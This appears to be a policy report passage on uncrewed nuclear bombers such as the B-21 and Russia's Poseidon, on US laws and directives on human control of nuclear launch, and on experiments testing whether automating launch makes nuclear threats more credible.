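Russia is the paper's main example. In 2012 Lieutenant General Anatoly Zhikharev, who commanded its long-range bombers, said Russia was considering an uncrewed nuclear bomber for "around 2040-2050", Gizmodo reported. Four years later, unnamed officials told the Russian outlet Pravda that a planned hypersonic bomber would have an uncrewed version. Velez-Green noted in CNAS's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016) that nobody had confirmed their statement. In December 2019 another general, Sergey Kobylash, said Russia's next-but-one strategic bomber would be uncrewed and arrive by 2040.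 C4ISRNET's *Will Russia's nuclear-armed bombers in 2040 be drones?* (2020) called the date aspirational.

That forecast was optimistic, because Russia must first finish the PAK DA, the bomber that comes before the uncrewed one. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the factory was still assembling the first prototype, which was for ground tests. The generals' remarks are good evidence that Russian commanders don't rule out an uncrewed nuclear bomber, but they give little reason to expect one.

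Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, is much closer to service. In October 2025 Russia launched one from a submarine and started its reactor, according to President Vladimir Putin. Kristensen and colleagues did not believe that it was operational as of March 2026. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that the *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a class designed to carry Poseidon, sailed for sea trials on 17 August. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026) that tests of the torpedo were continuing in late October and that Russian experts expected the first ones to go on combat duty before 2030.

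Putin has presented Poseidon as an answer to American missile defences, which fits the idea that states take such risks when they doubt their ability to retaliate. Prestige probably matters too, since Kristensen and colleagues list it among the motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the torpedo would add little to Russia's deterrent because it can reach only ships and coasts.

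On a direct run, the Poseidon torpedo works like a very slow missile. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. The two sides might agree to stop fighting in that time, but Russia might be unable to recall the torpedo because radio works badly underwater. It is unclear how much AI Poseidon uses. One Russian report suggested that AI could help it evade submarine hunters, but the naval analyst H.I. Sutton expects simple and fairly direct routes. As of 2019, there was no evidence that it could choose its own targets.

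Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert, told the newspaper Izvestia, as quoted by 凤凰网, that a Poseidon could instead wait motionless at sea and set off when it received a signal. Russia would then have an armed, uncrewed nuclear weapon on duty away from its submarine before anyone had decided to use it. That would defeat Cartwright's comparison, because Poseidon would have the same problem as an uncrewed bomber on patrol, and a poorer communications link. However, Boltenkov was describing what the weapon could do, and Russia has not announced that it will use it this way.

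### The B-21 in arguments about AI

Writers on military AI have used the American bomber to support different conclusions. Velez-Green argued in 2016 that militaries can and should automate many things, but that the Air Force should not automate nuclear bombers. In a 2019 paper, he, Horowitz and Scharre predicted that the United States was unlikely to fly nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft, because American officers had repeatedly said they were uncomfortable with the idea and because the country puts nuclear surety first.

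In a 2020 article for C4ISRNET, the journalist Kelsey Atherton contrasted the B-21 with Russia's plans and wrote that in 2014 the Air Force had "roundly rejected" nuclear missions without a crew. He was probably thinking of his own 2014 Popular Science interview, in which an anonymous official had said only what he expected. A reader of the 2020 article would take that expectation for settled policy.

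These writers support two claims that are easy to confuse, though someone could accept either one and reject the other. The first is that a military with strong incentives to use new technology chose to limit autonomy where mistakes would be worst. The second is that human control works better when the human is physically present.

There is decent evidence that the Air Force was cautious. Besides the officers' remarks, Horowitz and colleagues quote a 2013 Air Force report on the future of its drones, which warned that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed". The report added that the service might not consider drones for the job even then. This is closer to an official position than Rand's comment, though "may not" doesn't rule the mission out. But the B-21 can't yet fly without a crew, so the Air Force hasn't had to give up a working uncrewed nuclear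 bomber. It also plans to arm the B-21 with a nuclear cruise missile that flies to its target alone. The case would be a more persuasive precedent for restraint in AI if the Air Force had the capability and still declined to use it.

Much less evidence supports the claim about physical presence. Being able to reach a switch helps when software or a radio link fails, but nobody has published a test comparing how well crews and remote operators keep control of a nuclear-armed aircraft. The 2007 flight to Louisiana and the Air France crash show that people can be aboard and still not know what is happening. Anyone who cites the B-21 to argue that a person should approve an AI system's decisions is relying on the Air Force's caution. The bomber is not evidence that remote approval works or fails, because the officers who wanted a crew never tried it for this mission.

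Robert Farley, a political scientist at the University of Kentucky, discussed the proposal to fly the bomber with one pilot, which the Air Force has since turned down, in National Security Journal's *The B-21 Raider Is Far More Than Just a Stealth Bomber*, published around November 2025. He suggested that AI may be making the idea of keeping a human in the loop obsolete. He also made a version of Cartwright's point, that nuclear powers already accept missiles they can't recall. He worried that even if the United States kept autonomy out of its nuclear missions, an enemy might not be able to tell.

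An enemy can't tell from outside whether a B-21 is carrying nuclear bombs. If the Air Force began flying the aircraft uncrewed on conventional missions, the enemy couldn't tell whether anyone was aboard either. Keeping crews on nuclear flights might make those flights safer, but it would reassure an enemy only if the enemy believed that the United States always did so.

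## Law and policy on human control of nuclear launch

Federal law requires the B-21 to carry nuclear weapons, but no law, bill or national policy described here requires a person to be aboard when it does. The provisions on human control cover either the decision to use a nuclear weapon or the steps taken to carry out that decision. An uncrewed bomber sent by a president could therefore comply with a rule about the decision but violate one about the steps that follow.

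### The bomber's nuclear mandate

The Air Force originally planned to delay the bomber's nuclear role. General Norton Schwartz, then chief of staff, told a House committee on 2 November 2011 that the aircraft would initially carry only conventional weapons. Spring and Dodge (2011) objected to the delay in *Nuclear Certification for a New Bomber*. In April 2012 a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee (2012) included a nuclear certification requirement in its draft of the defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy.

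President Obama signed the U.S. Congress' *H. R. 4310* into law on 2 January 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defense Act Targets Future Bomber's Nuclear Gap*. Section 211 requires the Air Force secretary to ensure that the bomber is "capable of carrying strategic nuclear weapons" when it reaches initial operating capability, roughly the point at which a first unit can use it in war. The bomber must receive nuclear certification within two years of that date. The section is binding and does not mention a crew.

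Lawmakers were thinking about drones at the time. The next section of the same act covers an uncrewed strike aircraft for the Navy's carriers, and another provision stops the Air Force from retiring some of its Global Hawk surveillance drones. Two years earlier, Robert Gates had announced that the bomber would have a remotely piloted option. Congress did not require a crew on nuclear missions, but it had little reason to settle the matter because uncrewed flights were still far off.

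The Air Force had planned to add the nuclear role later, but it dropped that plan. A spokesman quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First LRS-B Will Have Nuclear Capability* promised that the first version would be nuclear-capable "on day one". To certify the aircraft, the Air Force must show that it works and can carry a nuclear payload, and that its base has qualified technicians and proper storage. A crewed B-21 can meet the deadline, so section 211 does not push the Air Force towards uncrewed nuclear flights either.

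Members of Congress may have discussed such flights in a hearing or committee report, but neither would bind the Air Force as a statute does.

### Congress on AI and nuclear launch

Congress has paid more attention to AI in nuclear launch than to bomber crews. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the bipartisan Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in 2023. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have barred federal spending on the use of an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or to choose or engage targets for one.

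The provision that did become law, section 1638 of the act for fiscal 2025, is much weaker. It declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". According to the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, these safeguards include "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing a president's decision on nuclear use, and checks that an order comes from the command authorities.

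This is official US policy, but the section contains no ban, spending limit or penalty, and it does not define what counts as a positive human action. It also supports the use of AI for some nuclear work, such as protecting early-warning networks and modelling how weapons function. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says the measure ensures that final authorisation remains "firmly under human control". Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, overstates its effect, since a policy about what "should" happen does not guarantee that it will.

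The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which became law on 18 December 2025, seems to have added nothing on human control of nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI systems, a team to set standards for AI models and a ban on Chinese systems such as DeepSeek. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers the nuclear provisions, including requirements that the Air Force report the B-21's costs and progress in six-month steps and give Congress a plan for the bomber fleet through 2040. Neither overview mentions crews or human control of launch. Both are selective, but a ban on automated launch would probably have been included.

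The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. The Republican majority accepted the language, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

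The draft also sets rules for autonomous weapons in general. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon must have a fail-safe way for people to take manual control and must send them enough data to monitor it. These rules might restrict an uncrewed bomber more than the nuclear ban would.

The Senate draft, numbered S. 4784 in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, was still not law in late October. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' versions on 15 October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only its committee. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put protections into the act. The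 two chambers have to agree on a single text, and provisions can be dropped in the process, as happened to a Senate deadline for the new Sentinel missile in the fiscal 2026 act.

### Executive policy and international statements

A president can set stricter rules than Congress has, and a later president can drop them. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This commitment is broader than anything Congress has enacted because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the steps after the order, and it applies to simple automation as well as AI.

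The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons. The department must follow the directive but can also rewrite it. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and its 2023 edition sets out a review process for new systems. Both requirements were still in place in July 2026, when the Arms Control Association noted that "appropriate levels of human judgment" had never been clearly defined.

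In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treated their statement as the same policy as section 1638. The two overlap, but the statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while section 1638 covers carrying it out. The statement was not a treaty and gave neither country a way to check whether the other was complying.

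A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which called for continued human control. The United States voted against it. Such resolutions do not bind states, and a government can oppose a text while agreeing with its main point, so the vote is weak evidence that the Trump administration wants to automate launch.

The administration is keen on autonomy in conventional weapons. It has also asked Congress to cut the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would make that office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts. We can't infer from either position whether the administration would let a nuclear bomber fly without a crew.

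### An uncrewed B-21 on a president's order

Suppose a president orders a nuclear strike and an uncrewed B-21 takes off with gravity bombs. In one version, two officers on the ground fly it over a radio link and command the release. In the other, software flies it to a target that people have chosen and drops the bombs without further human approval. No court or official has publicly applied the texts in the table to this case, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

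| Text | Force | Officers fly it remotely | Software flies it and drops the bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2013 act, section 211 | Binding law | Does not forbid | Does not forbid |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Executive policy that a president can replace | Does not forbid while the link works | Forbids |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon, which can revise it | Does not forbid | Unclear, because "appropriate" judgement has no clear definition |
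| Launch bill of 2023 | Never became law | Would not have forbidden | Might have forbidden, if the order to take off was not enough human control |
| Fiscal 2025 act, section 1638 | Statement of policy in law | Consistent with the policy | Unclear, and could only discourage it |
| Fiscal 2026 act | Binding law | No relevant provision in the published overviews | No relevant provision in the published overviews |
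| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Not law as of late October 2026 | Would not forbid while officers can intervene | Nuclear ban probably would not apply. General rules would forbid it if nobody could intervene |

None of these texts forbids the remotely flown version, because people make the decision, fly the aircraft and release the weapon. The two-person rule for taxiing older bombers is a bigger obstacle to both versions, unless the Air Force writes a different one for the B-21.

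The Senate's nuclear ban probably would not rule out a software-flown B-21, because the president would already have decided to launch. The Biden-Xi statement has the same gap. A lawyer could argue that software makes its own decision when it picks the moment of release, but that argument might also outlaw existing cruise missiles, whose onboard systems detonate the warhead long after the crew has launched them.

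The 2022 review is stricter because it covers executing the decision, and dropping the bomb is surely a critical part of that. Section 1638 also covers execution but is harder to apply. Someone must send the president's order and someone must send off the aircraft, and both are positive human actions. A Minuteman crew does little more when it turns its keys, and Congress plainly did not mean to object to the Minuteman. But the wording also supports a stricter reading, in which a bomber crew must consent to the release as well, and AI would compromise the principle by taking over that step.

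An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon could point out that people had chosen the target, but it would still have to show that an order given hours earlier left room for an appropriate level of human judgement.

A small design change would remove most of these problems: software could fly the bomber while an officer on the ground kept the decision to release its weapons. If the radio failed, a remotely flown bomber that carried on and dropped its bombs would be no different from one controlled by software alone, but one that turned back would keep the release under human control. The Senate draft would require a way for people to intervene, but it is unclear whether an aircraft would violate that requirement whenever an enemy jammed its radio.

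### Would automated launch make threats more effective?

Rules on human control are easier to keep if a country gains nothing by breaking them. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether a government might gain something by threatening to automate nuclear launch. The study is about a computer deciding to fire and doesn't involve uncrewed aircraft, whereas an uncrewed B-21 could carry out a decision that a president had already made. Horowitz co-wrote the 2019 paper on uncrewed nuclear bombers and later worked on emerging technology as a Pentagon official.

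The theory starts from the problem that a threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A computer would not take retaliation into account unless someone programmed it to. By handing the decision to a computer, a leader makes the threat more believable by giving up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

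During the Cold War, the Soviet Union partly automated nuclear launch with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a more junior official in a bunker. Adam Lowther proposed a nuclear drone in 2009. Ten years later, he and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own automated system, based on AI.

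Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Participants first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin that NATO must not use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, then a version in which he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Either Putin kept the final decision to launch, or an AI system would launch automatically when it detected the NATO attack. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked in this way, and rated their support for such an attack.

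The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public, about half of whom read each version. Automation raised the average estimate of the chance of a Russian nuclear strike by 12.3 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing the line from 10.9% to 20%.

In February 2024 the researchers repeated the test with about 1,060 people. They made an effect harder to find by removing the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but the difference in support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

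The third experiment, in October 2024, produced almost the opposite result. In it, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order. They estimated almost the same chance of a nuclear strike when Putin kept control (38.5%) as when he did not (39.1%). Yet automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, though the difference was only 0.18 points on the study's seven-point scale.

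This is a problem for the theory, which holds that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment tested neither. Making the threat explicit also had a larger effect than automating it. On the same scale, MPs moved 0.39 points from the vague warning to the explicit threat under Putin's control, and automation added less than half that amount.

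Automation also raised the public's estimate of the likelihood of an accidental launch by more than 13 points in the first experiment, while MPs' estimates showed no significant difference. Fear of accidents might discourage a government from adopting such a system, but it might also lead an opponent to back down.

Participants in the experiments read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which made the automation easy to believe in. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that states would be unlikely to share their source code and would have a reason to bluff, but they reply that an opponent might back down without being certain. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and think most leaders are unlikely to automate launch.

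They advise NATO countries not to automate nuclear launch, because a malfunction, a hack or too much trust in the computer could be catastrophic. They want governments to threaten sanctions against states that build such systems, and NATO to practise its response to automated threats in war games. They also recommend that nuclear powers strengthen their ability to retaliate after an attack, which would make automation less tempting.

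Finally, they propose a binding agreement against automated launch, although they admit that verifying it might be impossible. China, France, Britain and the United States have already made similar political commitments, but their 2025 paper does not list Russia among them. Countries that joined the agreement would also have to write the ban into domestic law. The Senate's draft would write much of it into US law, but section 1638 does not because it prohibits nothing.
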